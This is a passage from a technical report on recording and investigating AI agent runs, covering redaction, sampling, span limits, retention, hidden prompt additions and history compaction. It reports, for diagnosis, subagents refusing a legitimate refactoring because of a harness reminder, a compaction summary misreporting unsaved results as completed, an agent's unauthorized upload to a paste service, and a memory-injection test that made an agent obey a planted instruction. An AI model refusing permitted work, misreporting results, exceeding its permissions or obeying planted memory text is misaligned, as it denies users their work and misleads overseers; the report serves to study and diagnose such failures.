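Hashing an account number in a structured field is simple. In free text, software must first find the number, and it may miss sensitive values or redact harmless text that the investigator needs. The usual measures are recall, the share of sensitive values that the software finds, and precision, the share of its redactions that are correct. At 98% recall, 200 of every 10,000 sensitive values remain in the trace.

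Sentry lists the types of value it scrubs from agent data, and the list doesn't include names, telephone numbers or street addresses. Sentry gives no recall or precision for its scrubbing rules. An operator can measure both for a particular system by having people label a sample of that system's traces.

The e-mail pattern in Databricks' example shows why redaction patterns need to be tested separately on agent text. The pattern matches characters around an `@` sign, followed by a domain name. It misses `test%40example.com`, the form an address takes inside many web links. It also matches `git@github.com`, which appears in code repository addresses and doesn't identify anyone. Redacting `git@github.com` from a coding agent's trace could hide which host the agent downloaded code from.

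A missed value can also appear in the trace more than once. If the test output after call 3 of the example run contains a customer's e-mail address, the harness sends that output again with calls 4 to 8, and the compaction summary may carry the address into later calls. With full content capture, one miss can leave the address in the tool result and five model inputs.

### Minimal capture or restricted full capture

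Operators who record as little as possible have less to lose in a breach and less to search when someone asks for their data to be erased. In the forum thread *Urgent Need for Ability to DELETE Agent SDK Traces from Org Data*, a user complained that they had found no way to delete sensitive traces recorded by mistake on OpenAI's platform. OpenAI may have changed this since. Anthropic advises companies to record tool details only if they have approved their collector to hold such content.

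By contrast, the setup from LangWatch, a tracing company, turns on four of Claude Code's content switches "because the content is what makes a trace worth reading". The company has a commercial interest in fuller traces, but evaluators' experience supports the point. Kirgis and colleagues could not have found the faulty τ-Bench tasks from timings and token counts alone. People also tend to realize they need the content only after a failure, when it is too late to record it.

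Storing content separately from the trace addresses much of both arguments. Engineers can use the trace for everyday work, with keyed hashes for the identifiers they need to compare, while a few authorized people can open the full text during an investigation. Claude Code supports a version of this. With `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES=file:<dir>`, it writes complete request and response bodies to files and puts only their paths in the telemetry. The operator still has to protect those files and keep them available for as long as anyone may need to investigate.

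For high-stakes agents, recording full prompts and results with restricted access is the better choice if the operator can enforce the access rules and delete the content on schedule. An operator who can do neither should record less and accept that they won't be able to answer some questions about a run.

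## Spans lost to sampling, size limits and expiry

Even if an operator decides to record everything, spans can disappear or lose text at each stage they pass through before anyone can read them. The instrumentation creates a span with a tracing SDK, a library inside the agent's process. When the operation ends, the SDK queues the span and sends it in a batch, often through a collector, to a storage platform. Each stage tends to remove a different part of the run.

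### Head sampling

Operators who can't afford to store every trace store a sample. In head sampling, the SDK decides whether to keep a trace when the trace starts. In tail sampling, a collector waits until it has most or all of the trace's spans before deciding. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* says sampling is worth considering at 1,000 traces a second or more, but may be a poor choice for systems that regulations prohibit from dropping data or that produce only tens of small traces a second. Many agent systems produce fewer traces than that, although each trace can be large.

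Under OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK*, the specification for these libraries, an SDK keeps every trace it starts by default. If another program started the trace, the SDK copies that program's decision on whether to keep it. So if a website keeps 1% of its traces and passes its trace context to an agent, the agent's SDK discards 99% of the runs that the website starts, even though nobody set up sampling for the agent.

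LangSmith, LangChain's tracing platform, also stores every trace by default, and LangChain's *Sample traces* explains how to set a lower sampling rate. In Langfuse, an open-source tracing platform, the client library keeps or drops each trace at its first span. Langfuse receives no spans or evaluation scores for a dropped trace.

OpenTelemetry's newer probability sampler keeps a trace if a 56-bit random number $R$, normally part of the trace identifier, is greater than or equal to a threshold $T$. Setting $T = (1-p) \cdot 2^{56}$ keeps a share $p$ of all traces.

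Each trace has its own identifier, so the sampler decides separately for each one, even when several belong to the same session. This affects chat agents, which often store each exchange with the user as its own trace. LangChain's *Observability concepts* explains that LangSmith can link these traces as a "thread", but it can only link traces it has received. If the SDK samples each trace in a 20-trace session separately at a rate of 0.1, the chance of keeping all 20 is $0.1^{20}$, and the chance of keeping none is $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. The alternative is to keep or discard whole sessions at the same rate.

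| | Sampling by trace | Sampling by session |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of traces kept per session | 2 | 2 |
| Sessions kept whole | 1 in $10^{20}$ | 1 in 10 |
| Sessions with nothing kept | 12% | 90% |
| Chance of keeping both of two given traces | 1% | 10% |

Sampling by session and sampling by trace have the same storage costs on average. Sampling by session is much better for an investigator who needs to connect a mistake in one exchange with its cause in an earlier one. Sampling by trace covers more sessions, so it usually gives better estimates of measures such as how often a tool fails.

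To sample by session, developers can give all 20 traces the same random number, $R$. OpenTelemetry lets a program set $R$ itself, in a field called `rv` that travels with the trace context, and forbids SDKs from overwriting it. The program must have the session ID before it creates the first span of each trace. The probability sampler should also record $T$ for the traces it keeps, so that readers can calculate the sampling rate.

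### Limits on a single span

The SDK limits how much a span can hold while its operation is running. OpenTelemetry's *Common specification concepts* sets a default limit of 128 attributes, the named fields of a span. The SDK discards any new attribute that would exceed it. A span can also hold up to 128 events, which are timestamped notes, and up to 128 links to other spans.

A span that reaches the attribute limit keeps its earliest attributes and loses any added later. If an instrumentation stores each message of the history as two attributes, one for the role and one for the text, it reaches the limit after at most 64 messages. The newest messages are then missing, and so are the model's reply and the token counts if the instrumentation adds them after the response arrives.

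OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variable Specification* sets no default limit on the length of text, but operators can set one with `OTEL_ATTRIBUTE_VALUE_LENGTH_LIMIT`. If the limit is 4,000 characters (about 1,000 tokens of English) and the instrumentation stores a model call's messages as a single, longer JSON string, the SDK keeps only that many characters from the start. The shortened string may contain only the oldest messages, and it is no longer valid JSON. If the messages are stored as structured data, the SDK shortens each text separately and the structure stays valid.

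SDKs must make the number of discarded attributes, events and links available to the exporter, the component that sends spans out. This requirement doesn't cover shortened text, and SDKs don't have to log a warning when they shorten it. Operators can raise all these limits, but faulty code that keeps adding attributes could then use up the agent process's memory and crash it.

### The export queue

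With batching, the SDK holds finished spans in a memory queue with room for 2,048 spans by default. It sends up to 512 at a time, either when that many are waiting or about five seconds after the previous export. It runs one export at a time and cancels any that takes longer than 30 seconds. When the queue is full, the SDK drops further spans.

Suppose one process runs several hundred evaluation agents that together finish 700 spans a second, while the exporter sends only 500. The queue grows by 200 spans a second and is full after $2048 / 200 \approx 10$ seconds. The SDK then drops 200 of every 700 spans, or about 29%. Over a one-minute burst, it drops about 10,000 of 42,000 spans. If the collector stops responding, the queue fills in about three seconds. The SDK also drops any batch whose export fails, although the exporter may retry before it reports a failure.

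According to Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Environment Variables Reference*, a full queue drops spans silently, and the only symptom is missing spans under load. Doubling the queue to 4,096 spans would delay the overflow in this example to about 20 seconds. A larger queue therefore helps with short bursts, but if spans keep arriving faster than they are exported, the system needs a faster exporter or fewer spans. A larger queue also uses more memory, and even the default queue can grow to about 410 MB if spans with full content average 200 KB.

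The Go SDK has another option, `BlockOnQueueFull`, described in OpenTelemetry's *batch_span_processor.go*. When the queue is full, this option makes the agent wait for space so that the SDK doesn't drop the span. The trace is more complete, but recording can slow the agent down and may cause timeouts that wouldn't have happened otherwise.

### Process exit before the last export

A short run rarely fills the queue, but its process may exit before the SDK has sent the last spans. In the example run, the span for call 12 and the root `invoke_agent` span end moments before the process does. If the SDK loses both, the trace stops after the tool that call 11 requested, and an investigator could easily conclude that the agent crashed, even though the developer has its closing message.

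The usual fix is to flush the queue, which means sending everything in it before the process exits. Langfuse's *Event Queuing/Batching* recommends this for serverless functions, which the hosting service may freeze or stop as soon as they return. The details matter, however:

- In the Python library of Laminar, another tracing platform, `flush()` starts the export on a background thread. The process can exit before that thread finishes, so Laminar offers `force_flush()`, which waits.
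- Langfuse's `flush` logs network errors and retries, but it never raises an exception, so the program can't catch a failure that way.
- An OpenTelemetry flush with a time limit may abandon some spans to meet the limit.

Flushing makes the program wait at exit, and it doesn't help if the operating system kills the process first. Sending each span as soon as it ends limits the loss in that case but takes many more requests. On its free plan, Langfuse accepts 1,000 tracing requests a minute from a whole organization, or about 17 a second. An operator who sends each span separately could exceed this limit and lose spans as a result.

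With OpenTelemetry's batching, an operation still running when the process dies also leaves no record, because the SDK exports a span only after it ends. LangSmith accepts a record when an operation starts and an update when it ends, so the first record can survive a crash. On Braintrust, another platform, an early exit can leave a trace with empty fields or one that stays "in progress" indefinitely, according to Braintrust's *Empty traces with flush race conditions*. The operation's result is still missing, but the reader can tell that the operation began.

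### Limits on requests and stored traces

Spans with full content can be too large for the platform that receives them. Langfuse accepts at most 5 MB per request. At four characters a token, a model call with 61,000 input tokens contains about 240 KB of text, so about 20 such spans fill a request. OpenTelemetry's default batch can hold 512 spans. A 4 MB screenshot exceeds the limit on its own, because it takes up 5.3 MB once the instrumentation encodes it as text. If the platform refuses a request and the exporter reports a failure, the SDK drops the whole batch, including any small spans in it.

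Smaller batches reduce this risk but need more requests. Storing large content outside the trace avoids it.

Platforms also limit the size of a trace or the amount of data a customer sends. LangSmith rejects any spans (which it calls runs) beyond 25,000 in a trace, according to LangChain's *Usage and billing*. The longest traces therefore lose their final spans. Grafana's *Usage limits* lists a maximum trace size in bytes.

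LangSmith's hourly limits apply to all of a customer's traces together. If the harness creates a 2 MB span and updates it to 3 MB within the same hour, LangSmith counts 5 MB, because the update sends the earlier content again. Once a customer exceeds a limit, LangSmith refuses new data with an error code. Its SDK retries, but can run out of attempts during a long overload. The hourly limits reset at the start of each clock hour, so spans may be missing until exactly 15:00, for example, and present afterwards. LangChain's *Manage billing in your account* gives a limit of 5,000 traces a month for personal accounts without a payment card. A large evaluation can exceed that in a day.

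### Tail sampling and long runs

Tail sampling lets operators keep traces based on what happened in them, such as every trace with an error. The OpenTelemetry collector's version, described in pkg.go.dev's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026), groups spans by trace and holds them in memory, by default for 30 seconds, before deciding whether to keep each one. Most web requests finish well within that time, but an agent run can take an hour, and its root span arrives last because it ends last.

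Suppose an agent works for 20 minutes, a tool fails in minute 15, and the collector keeps only traces with errors. After 30 seconds it has found no error, so it discards the trace. What happens to the later spans depends on whether the collector still has a record of that decision:

- If it does, it discards them too, and the error is lost.
- If it doesn't, it treats them as a new trace and decides again after another 30 seconds. It can then keep the error and what followed, but the steps that led up to it are gone.

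The collector holds 50,000 traces by default and removes the oldest to make room. When it is busy, it may remove a trace before deciding whether to keep it, and that trace's spans are lost. A separate cache, off by default, can store decisions for longer. A large enough cache of "keep" decisions preserves spans that arrive after the collector has chosen to keep their trace, but it can't correct a decision made too early.

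Waiting an hour before each decision would catch the error, but the collector would have to hold far more data. At 20 new runs a second, 72,000 traces would be waiting, more than the default limit. At 5 MB each, they would take up 360 GB. Operators can reduce the amount held by setting a long maximum wait and configuring the collector to decide soon after the root span arrives, since the run is then normally over. A run that crashes never sends its root span, so its trace stays in memory for the full hour. All spans of a trace must also reach the same collector instance, which in large systems requires an extra layer of collectors.

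A sampling rule that keeps traces with errors can miss serious harm, because agents can do harm without causing an error. The unauthorized upload to a paste service that Bühler and colleagues cite probably looked like a successful web request, so such a rule would not have selected it. Keeping a larger share of errors than successes also distorts statistics. If 50 of 1,000 runs contain an error, and the collector keeps all 50 plus a tenth of the others, it stores 145 traces. A reader who doesn't know the rule would calculate an error rate of 34%, when the real rate is 5%.

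The collector can optionally record which rule caused it to keep each span, in the field `tailsampling.policy`. A reader who also knows the sampling rates can then count each successful run ten times to recover the true proportion.

### Retention periods

Platforms delete old traces or cut off access to them, often before anyone has a reason to look at them. According to Langfuse's *Data Retention*, traces are deleted only if a project sets a retention period, but the cloud plan determines how long users can access them. General trace stores have their own retention periods, and Google Cloud doesn't let customers change the one for its trace bucket.

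| Platform | How long traces remain available |
|---|---|
| LangSmith, base tier | 14 days |
| LangSmith, extended tier | 180 days by default, which is also the maximum for new cloud traces since September 14, 2026 |
| Langfuse Cloud | 30 days, 90 days or 3 years, depending on the plan |
| Langfuse on the operator's own servers | Indefinitely, unless the operator sets a period |
| Google Cloud, trace bucket | 30 days |

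Parts of a session can expire at different times. In LangSmith, a rule can move every trace with an error to the extended tier. If one trace in a session of 20 failed, only that trace may remain after 14 days, unless the rule applies to whole threads. Langfuse deletes old data every night, based on each span's own start time. If a run started before the cutoff and continued past it, Langfuse deletes the early steps one night and the later ones the next.

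Some data outlasts the trace. LangSmith keeps metadata for its monitoring charts, so a run can still appear in the totals after its text is gone. Inputs and outputs copied into a LangSmith dataset also remain. Langfuse datasets may refer to a trace that no longer exists.

Extended retention costs more, and changing LangSmith's default retention period normally affects only new traces. Langfuse can regularly copy its data to storage that the operator controls, but the operator must pay for and secure that storage, and delete the copies when privacy rules require it. After an incident, investigators should export the relevant traces immediately, because Langfuse can't recover deleted traces.

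### Signs of a lost span

Readers can notice some losses from the trace itself, although several causes may leave the same sign.

| What the reader sees | Possible causes | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Spans whose parent is missing | Exit before the last export, a full queue, or a parent that another program's sampler discarded | Whether the process exited normally |
| No final step or closing message | Exit before the last export, or a limit on the size of a trace | Whether the user received an answer, and whether the trace is near the limit |
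| Only the later part of a run | A second tail-sampling decision, or partial expiry | The collector's waiting time and the trace's age |
| Text that stops mid-sentence, or many texts of exactly the same length | A limit on text length | The SDK's settings |
| Spans missing from many traces at the same time | A full queue, or requests that the platform refused | The load at that time, and whether the gap ended on the hour |

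A missing parent is a limited sign of lost spans in agent traces, because most of these traces are shallow. The example run has one root span, 12 model calls and at least 11 tool executions. If all the calls and tools sit directly under the root, only losing the root leaves other spans without a parent. When one of those 24 spans is lost at random, that happens one time in 24, and otherwise the tree still looks complete. With full content capture, the next model input may still reveal a lost tool span.

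Other losses leave no sign in the stored traces. Head sampling and expiry can remove a whole run, and a length limit can cut a text at the end of a sentence, so the text looks complete. A reader needs other records to find these losses. Application logs can help find runs lost to sampling, because OpenTelemetry creates identifiers even for spans that it doesn't record. If a log contains a trace identifier that the trace store lacks, the run may have happened without being stored. The tail-sampling collector also counts the traces it removed before deciding whether to keep them, under `sampling_trace_dropped_too_early`, and a value above zero means that the store is incomplete.

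Developers can make more losses visible by having the harness number its steps and write the total both on the root span and in a separate log. This adds a few bytes to each span. If the trace of the example run has steps 1 to 6 and 8 to 24, the reader knows that step 7 is missing.

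## Text added to the model's input outside the log

A trace can record every span and chat message and still omit much of the model's input. Before each model call, the harness adds instructions, tool definitions and details about the machine to the user's request. A memory system may add notes from earlier sessions, and the provider may add more text after it receives the request. A chat log normally contains little of this added text.

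### Additions by the harness

The system prompt contains standing instructions that the harness sends with every model call. Codex's system prompt for GPT-5 has several hundred lines on editing, planning and the sandbox, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026). The harness also sends tool definitions with each call, which give each tool's name, description and parameters. The descriptions can contain instructions too.

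Anthropic's *Explore the context window* lists text that Claude Code loads before the user types anything and gives typical sizes. None of the following appears in the user's terminal.

| Added text | Tokens | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 4,200 | Instructions on behavior, tool use and formatting |
| Auto memory | 680 | Notes the agent wrote in earlier sessions, up to 200 lines or 25 KB |
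| Environment information | 280 | Working directory, platform, shell and operating system version |
| MCP tool names | 120 | Names only, because full definitions load when a task needs them |

Claude Code also puts the git branch, status and recent commits at the end of the system prompt.

Project instruction files, such as `CLAUDE.md`, give the agent instructions for working in a particular code repository. According to Anthropic, Claude Code delivers `CLAUDE.md` as a user message right after the system prompt, so in a captured request it can look like something the developer typed. Claude Code reads the file when the session starts, not at each turn. If the developer edits the file during the session, the old text stays in the model's input until the developer compacts the history or opens the file through the `/memory` command. An investigator who opens the file later may read instructions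 the agent never had.

Reminders are short instructions that the harness inserts during a run, sometimes at the end of a tool result. Someone reading the trace can easily miss them because a tool span may record the result as the tool returned it, before the harness added the reminder.

The wording of all these additions changes between versions. Zechner (2025), in *I was 40+ years old when Claude hacked itself*, compared versions of Claude Code's instructions. One version had an instruction not to consider or respond to certain background text unless it was highly relevant. A later version restricted only responding. This change alone could make two runs with identical chat messages differ.

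### The size of the additions

Mason (2026), in *The Missing Memory Hierarchy*, measured the stored transcripts of 857 Claude Code sessions from one heavy user. Tool results made up 79.4% of the conversation's bytes, the assistant's text 12.7% and the user's text 7.9%. These shares add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for the system prompt or the tool definitions.

Mason also put a gateway between Claude Code and the provider and captured 99 complete requests from five sessions. Each request contained the same 18 tool definitions, 63,088 bytes in all, or about 26% of everything sent. The median session in the larger collection used three of those tools. The system prompt, project instructions and memory files made up another 11.0%. The breakdown based on transcripts therefore omitted more than a third of what the harness sent.

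That share comes from one user and a small sample. It also depends on the length of the session, since the additions stay about the same size while the history grows. In a test reported in *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (Chen and Shi, 2026), Claude Code's input was 23,275 tokens before the agent had read any file and 38,744 tokens eight turns later. If the additions stayed the same size, their share fell from nearly all of the input to about 60%. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) implies a lower share for longer work, since it estimates that tool outputs fill 70–80% of the context in a typical session of OpenDev, another coding agent.

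The amount of added text also depends heavily on the harness and its tools. Chen and Shi report about 31 tool definitions (29,000 tokens) for Claude Code with no MCP servers, 60 to 90 definitions (44,000 to 65,000 tokens) with them, and only about nine definitions for Codex. These figures come from several setups, and both researchers work for a company that makes software to shorten such requests. However, an independent study, *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026), also found large differences when it compared seven harnesses on the same programming task. Without any MCP server attached, the two simplest harnesses cost between 5 and 28 times less to run than the other five. Part of that gap comes from differences in the number of model calls rather than from added text.

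### Notes from memory

A memory system stores notes and later retrieves the ones that seem relevant. If the agent calls a memory tool, the trace may contain a tool span with the query but no result. If the harness automatically searches memory before a model call, the chat log may show only the user's message.

The query alone is not a reliable record of the notes it returned. The same query can return different notes a week later, because the agent has added or rewritten some and the search may rank them differently.

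One sentence stored in an agent's memory can affect every later reply. In a security test, Cisco added to Claude Code's auto memory a harmless instruction to begin every response with a certain string, and the agent complied on every prompt. Someone reading only the chat log would see the string in each reply but no request for it.

### Additions by gateways and providers

A gateway can change a request after the harness has logged it. Mason's gateway adds two tools, lets the model call them, and intercepts the calls before they reach the harness, so the harness has no record of the tools' definitions or the calls.

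Chen and Shi's gateway removes tool definitions that it rates as irrelevant to the current step. In their tests, the filter sometimes removed Codex's shell tool, and the agent then stopped running commands and asked the user to paste in files. The harness's own log would still have listed the shell tool. Chen and Shi fixed the filter by exempting a list of essential tools.

Providers also add text to the model's input. Anthropic states that its interface automatically includes a system prompt when a request contains tools. For Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, this prompt takes 286 tokens if the tool-choice setting is `auto` or `none`. Anthropic's October 2025 documentation listed 346 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under those settings, and 313 if the request required the model to use a tool. The added text therefore depends on the model and the tool-choice setting.

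OpenAI's Responses API can also store the conversation history. The harness then sends only the new message and the identifier of the previous response, `previous_response_id`, and OpenAI's server adds the earlier messages to the input. A complete copy of such a request therefore contains only the latest part of the conversation. Codex doesn't rely on this and resends its whole history, so its requests include the earlier messages.

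The server carries messages over from one response to the next, but OpenAI's *Compact a response* explains that it doesn't carry over the `instructions` field. To reconstruct the input of call 6, an investigator needs the messages from the earlier calls and the instructions from call 6.

The next table lists where a reader can find each kind of addition.

| Added text | Visible at | Not visible at |
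|---|---|---|
| System prompt, tool definitions, reminders, project instructions, environment details | Harness, if it records the assembled request; gateway; inference server | Chat logs; tool servers, apart from the definitions of their own tools |
| Notes from memory | The same places, and the memory store if it logs results | Tool spans that hold only the query |
| Text added by a gateway | The gateway's outgoing request; inference server | Harness |
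| The provider's prompt for tool use | Inference server | Harness; gateway |
| History held by the provider | The provider's stored responses; inference server | A request body that contains only an identifier |

Recording in the operating system usually reveals only that the harness opened an instruction file.

### A refusal with no visible cause

In April 2026, a Claude Code user reported that three out of five subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts, had refused to write any code when asked to restructure part of an open-source project (Pico, 2026, *When Your Coding Agent Refuses to Edit Your Own Code*). The harness had added a reminder to every result from the file-reading and search tools. The reminder was meant to prevent help with malware, but it included the words "you MUST refuse to improve or augment the code" without limiting them to malicious code.

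Suppose a trace of one of these subagents stores each tool result as the tool returned it. The trace and the request before the refusal would then differ in one place:

| Part of the input | In the trace | In the request body |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Restructure this module | The same |
| The result of reading the file | The source code | The source code, followed by the reminder |

A sentence in the harness caused the model's behavior, but a developer reading only the trace would probably conclude that the model had mistaken harmless code for malware, and might rewrite the task or switch models.

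An agent's own messages can help a developer find a cause that the log doesn't show. According to Rentier Digital, when the main agent asked one subagent why it had stopped, the subagent replied that reminders from the harness took priority over the user's instructions. Alier Forment and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a configuration error made all of a tool server's requests fail. Their records contained no error, and only the agent's closing message named the faulty setting. But a model can give a false explanation of its behavior, so the developer still needs the request body to confirm that it contained the reminder.

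The developer can test whether the reminder caused the refusal by sending the captured request several times with the reminder and several times without it. One run of each would be weak evidence, because two of the five subagents went ahead despite the reminder.

A user in Hacker News' *Regression* reported the same problem in Claude Managed Agents, a service where Anthropic runs the harness. The agent checked each file, found no malware and still stopped. Customers of such a service can't capture the harness's requests on their own network.

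### Recovering the additions

The most useful record is the complete request body, captured at the last point the operator controls. If a gateway changes requests, the operator needs the version the gateway sends to the provider. Claude Code can also save bodies through `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES`. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, setting this to `1` puts each body in the telemetry and truncates it at 60 KB by default. Mason's 18 tool definitions alone exceed that limit. The file option avoids the truncation and saves a separate body for each retry, but still omits the model's extended thinking.

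The `user_system_prompt` field contains only text that the operator supplied, so it leaves out the harness's built-in instructions. Claude Code sends the field once per session.

Capturing traffic can change the model's input. Chen and Shi found that Claude Code's tool definitions grew from about 40,000 to 57,000 tokens per turn when they replaced Anthropic's address with that of a local gateway. This may be because Claude Code then loads full definitions at the start instead of on demand.

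Malwarebytes reported in July 2026 that Claude Code made a smaller change to the date line, which encoded information about the user's endpoint and time zone in a way that most people reading logs would miss. According to Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained*, this happened only when the user had set a non-Anthropic endpoint. To find such a change, an operator has to compare the two requests byte by byte, since the text looks the same on screen.

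For an agent that normally connects straight to the provider, saving requests in the harness, if it can do so, is usually better than adding a gateway because the endpoint stays the same. A gateway is still useful for checking the harness's copy, but Alier Forment and colleagues couldn't use one with a subscription account, which worked only with the vendor's own endpoint. Claude Code also doesn't send its trace context to custom endpoints by default. To match a gateway's log to the harness's spans, operators can set `CLAUDE_CODE_PROPAGATE_TRACEPARENT=1`.

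Operators who can't keep every request body should at least record the harness version and a hash of each instruction file and each set of tool definitions. They should hash the text as the harness loaded it and keep one copy of each distinct text. For Mason's 99 requests, they would store 63 KB of tool definitions once instead of 6.2 MB of repeated copies.

A version number alone may not identify the system prompt. Antunovic claims in *Claude Code Has a Remote Instruction Channel* that Claude Code fetches text from an Anthropic server at startup and inserts it into the prompt. The claim comes from a developer's blog post and has no independent confirmation, but an operator can check it by comparing prompts captured from two sessions of the same version.

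For notes retrieved from memory, the operator should save the exact text returned, the order of the notes, and each note's identifier and version. If the harness shortens or filters the notes before adding them to the input, the operator should also save the resulting text.

OpenAI's *Conversation state* gives a default retention period of 30 days for history stored as response objects on OpenAI's servers. During that time, customers can view the objects in the dashboard or retrieve them through the API. The 30-day limit doesn't apply to messages in a Conversation object, another way to store history. If a developer sets `store: false`, OpenAI doesn't save the response for later retrieval, so the harness must keep its own copy.

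The harness should also save each identifier as it arrives. In *New*, an OpenAI Developer Community forum thread from the feature's launch, a user complained that the API had no way to list stored conversations. Unless OpenAI has since added one, an investigator without the identifier may be unable to find a history that still exists.

### Provider text that customers cannot recover

Captures on the customer's side don't include text that the provider adds after receiving the request. Anthropic's figure of 286 tokens gives the length of one addition but not its wording, and there may be other additions. Anthropic's *Token counting* says that the company's counts are estimates and may include tokens that it adds for "system optimizations" and doesn't bill for. Comparing token totals can suggest that text is missing but can't recover the text.

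Asking for the instructions is unreliable, because the model may refuse, paraphrase or make something up. The operator can record the model name, date and tool-choice setting for each call, in case the provider later discloses what it added. An operator who needs the complete input has to run the model on their own inference server and record the token sequence there.

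## History shortened or summarized during the run

A long run eventually fills the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process in one call. Harnesses and providers make room by dropping, truncating or summarizing earlier history. After that, the model's input differs from the conversation that a trace viewer displays.

### Five ways to shorten the history

| Method | What the model reads afterwards | What a typical trace shows |
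|---|---|---|
| Dropping the oldest messages | The remaining messages, often with no sign of a gap | The whole conversation, if the viewer joins the messages from every call |
| Clearing old tool results | The tool calls, with a placeholder for each old result | Every result in full |
| Cutting a long tool result | The beginning, the end or both | The full result on the tool span |
| Summarizing in the harness | A summary, sometimes followed by the latest messages | Either the full conversation or a new one that starts with the summary |
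| Compacting on the provider's servers | A summary, sometimes with some earlier messages | The full history, plus a block that may be encrypted |

One harness can use several of these methods. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* describes settings for the first four. Docker's agent can drop the oldest messages (but never system or user messages), replace old tool calls with a placeholder, and cut the middle out of long results. These three settings are off by default, but summarizing is on and starts when the session reaches 90% of the context window. Operators can assign the summary to a cheaper model than the agent's main model.

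Which records are wrong depends on where the history is shortened. Pydantic's *Compaction* describes strategies that edit the history just before each request goes out, so instrumentation that copies the history any earlier records text that won't reach the model. A gateway can also shorten the history after the harness has logged the request. LiteLLM's *Claude Code* describes a gateway that can clear old tool results or insert a summary itself.

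If the provider shortens the history, even a complete request body doesn't show exactly what the model saw. Anthropic's *Context editing* says the company's servers can clear old tool results after a request arrives. By default, clearing starts above 100,000 input tokens and keeps the three most recent tool uses. The customer's application keeps the "full, unmodified conversation history". The response gives the number of cleared results in a field called `applied_edits`, but instrumentation that copies only the text and token counts won't record it. Anthropic clears the oldest results first, so a reader who has that number and knows which tools the operator exempted can work out which results were cleared.

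Anthropic's servers can also summarize the history. In the version described in Anthropic's *Compaction*, they do this by default at 150,000 input tokens and return the summary in a readable `compaction` block. The harness may keep sending the old messages, but the server drops everything before the block. A captured request can therefore contain the whole history even though the model receives only the summary and what follows it. In a newer version, described in AWS's *Compaction*, the harness requests the summary separately, then sends the signed block in place of the old messages.

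When OpenAI compacts the history, it returns an encrypted item that it calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". Its server can do this partway through a response, so the model may write the beginning and end of that response from different inputs.

The name of a compaction setting may not identify the method used to shorten the history. The automatic strategy in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, tries the provider's own compaction first and falls back to a summary, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*.

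### How often coding agents' inputs shrink

Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington measured this in everyday coding work in *TraceLab*. They collected session logs from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. The project's website, SyFI TraceLab, has results for a larger collection of 8,058 sessions and 665,453 steps. A step is one model call, and its total input is the sum of its cached and new tokens. The researchers compared each step's total input with that of the previous step in the same session.

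| | Claude | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Steps compared | 300,062 | 334,681 |
| Input grew | 99.59% | 97.18% |
| Input shrank | 0.34% | 2.81% |
| Shrank by at most 1,024 tokens | 0.04% | 0.89% |
| Shrank by an amount in between | 0.07% | 1.30% |
| Shrank by at least 50,000 tokens | 0.22% | 0.62% |
| Sessions with at least one compaction | 4.4% | 17.4% |

For the last row, SyFI TraceLab counts a drop in input as a compaction if the input falls by at least 64,000 tokens, starts from at least 75% of the session's maximum, and does not return to 75% of its earlier level within three steps. Of 2,750 large drops, 2,520 qualified. (The website gives the minimum for a large drop as 50,000 tokens in one place and 64,000 in another, but the counts nearly agree, so both tables probably use the same limit.) In the smaller collection that Zhu and colleagues analyzed, the input shrank on 0.39% of Claude steps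 and 3.43% of Codex steps.

These percentages make shortened histories look rarer than they are. If a session has 200 model calls and one compaction after call 100, the input shrinks on only 0.5% of steps, but the model reads a shortened history in half the calls. The measurements also miss small reductions, because the input still grows if the harness clears 3,000 tokens of old results and adds a 4,000-token file.

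About 79% of the compactions came after a tool result, in the middle of the agent's work, so there is usually no user message near the break. Codex's input, however, shrank on 20.91% of the steps that began with a user message and on only 0.85% of those that began with a tool result. Many of these drops are too small to be compactions, and one possible cause is that reasoning from the previous request is no longer included in the input.

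The sessions come from the researchers' own circle, and other developers may work differently. The public data also omit all message text, so outsiders can study when the input shrank but not what was lost.

### Two opposite errors

A trace can contain history that the model no longer had. A reader who sees the agent act against a fact in that history may wrongly conclude that the model ignored it. This error is likely when a trace viewer joins messages by conversation identifier, or when the provider shortens the history.

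The opposite error occurs when the trace contains only the summary. The reader then knows what the model read but, without the original text, can't check whether it was true. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which Claude Code was running a script that was supposed to send a series of queries to an outside service and save the results in a file. The first two queries, A1 and A2, succeeded, and their results appeared in the terminal, but a timeout killed the script, with exit code 143, before it could save them.

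The compaction summary listed A1 and A2 as completed, with specific results. The agent in a new session, running a different model version, accepted this as fact, and so did the paper's author. The author later opened the output file and found 11 failed queries and no successful ones. The failures presumably came from another run, since the killed script hadn't saved its results.

The service did return these two results, although the paper's subtitle refers to tools that "fabricate" results. The summary wrongly presented output on the screen as a completed and saved result, and it omitted the exit code. The evidence is one case from one heavy user. The paper also reports three other failures from the same two days, including an outdated file listing, but does not say that a summary played a role in any of them.

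The author also argues that users can't check a summary against raw session logs. That is probably too strong, because Claude Code's local session transcript survives compaction and marks where it happened, according to *claude compaction viewer*, a third-party tool. Anyone who still had the transcript could look for the exit code, but someone with only the new session's trace would find a confident statement and no reason to doubt it.

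### Actions after a summary

Even an accurate summary may not affect the model as the original text did. Min, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), using a method called TRACE, which is separate from TraceLab. Their agent worked on 147 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that agents operate through code. MiniMax-M3 both did the tasks and wrote the summaries.

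At each of 590 compaction points, the researchers restored the state of the apps and let the agent continue with either the recent history in its original form or the new summary plus the most recent exchange. They ran each version five times for a session's first compaction and three times for later ones, for a total of 4,640 runs of at most five actions each.

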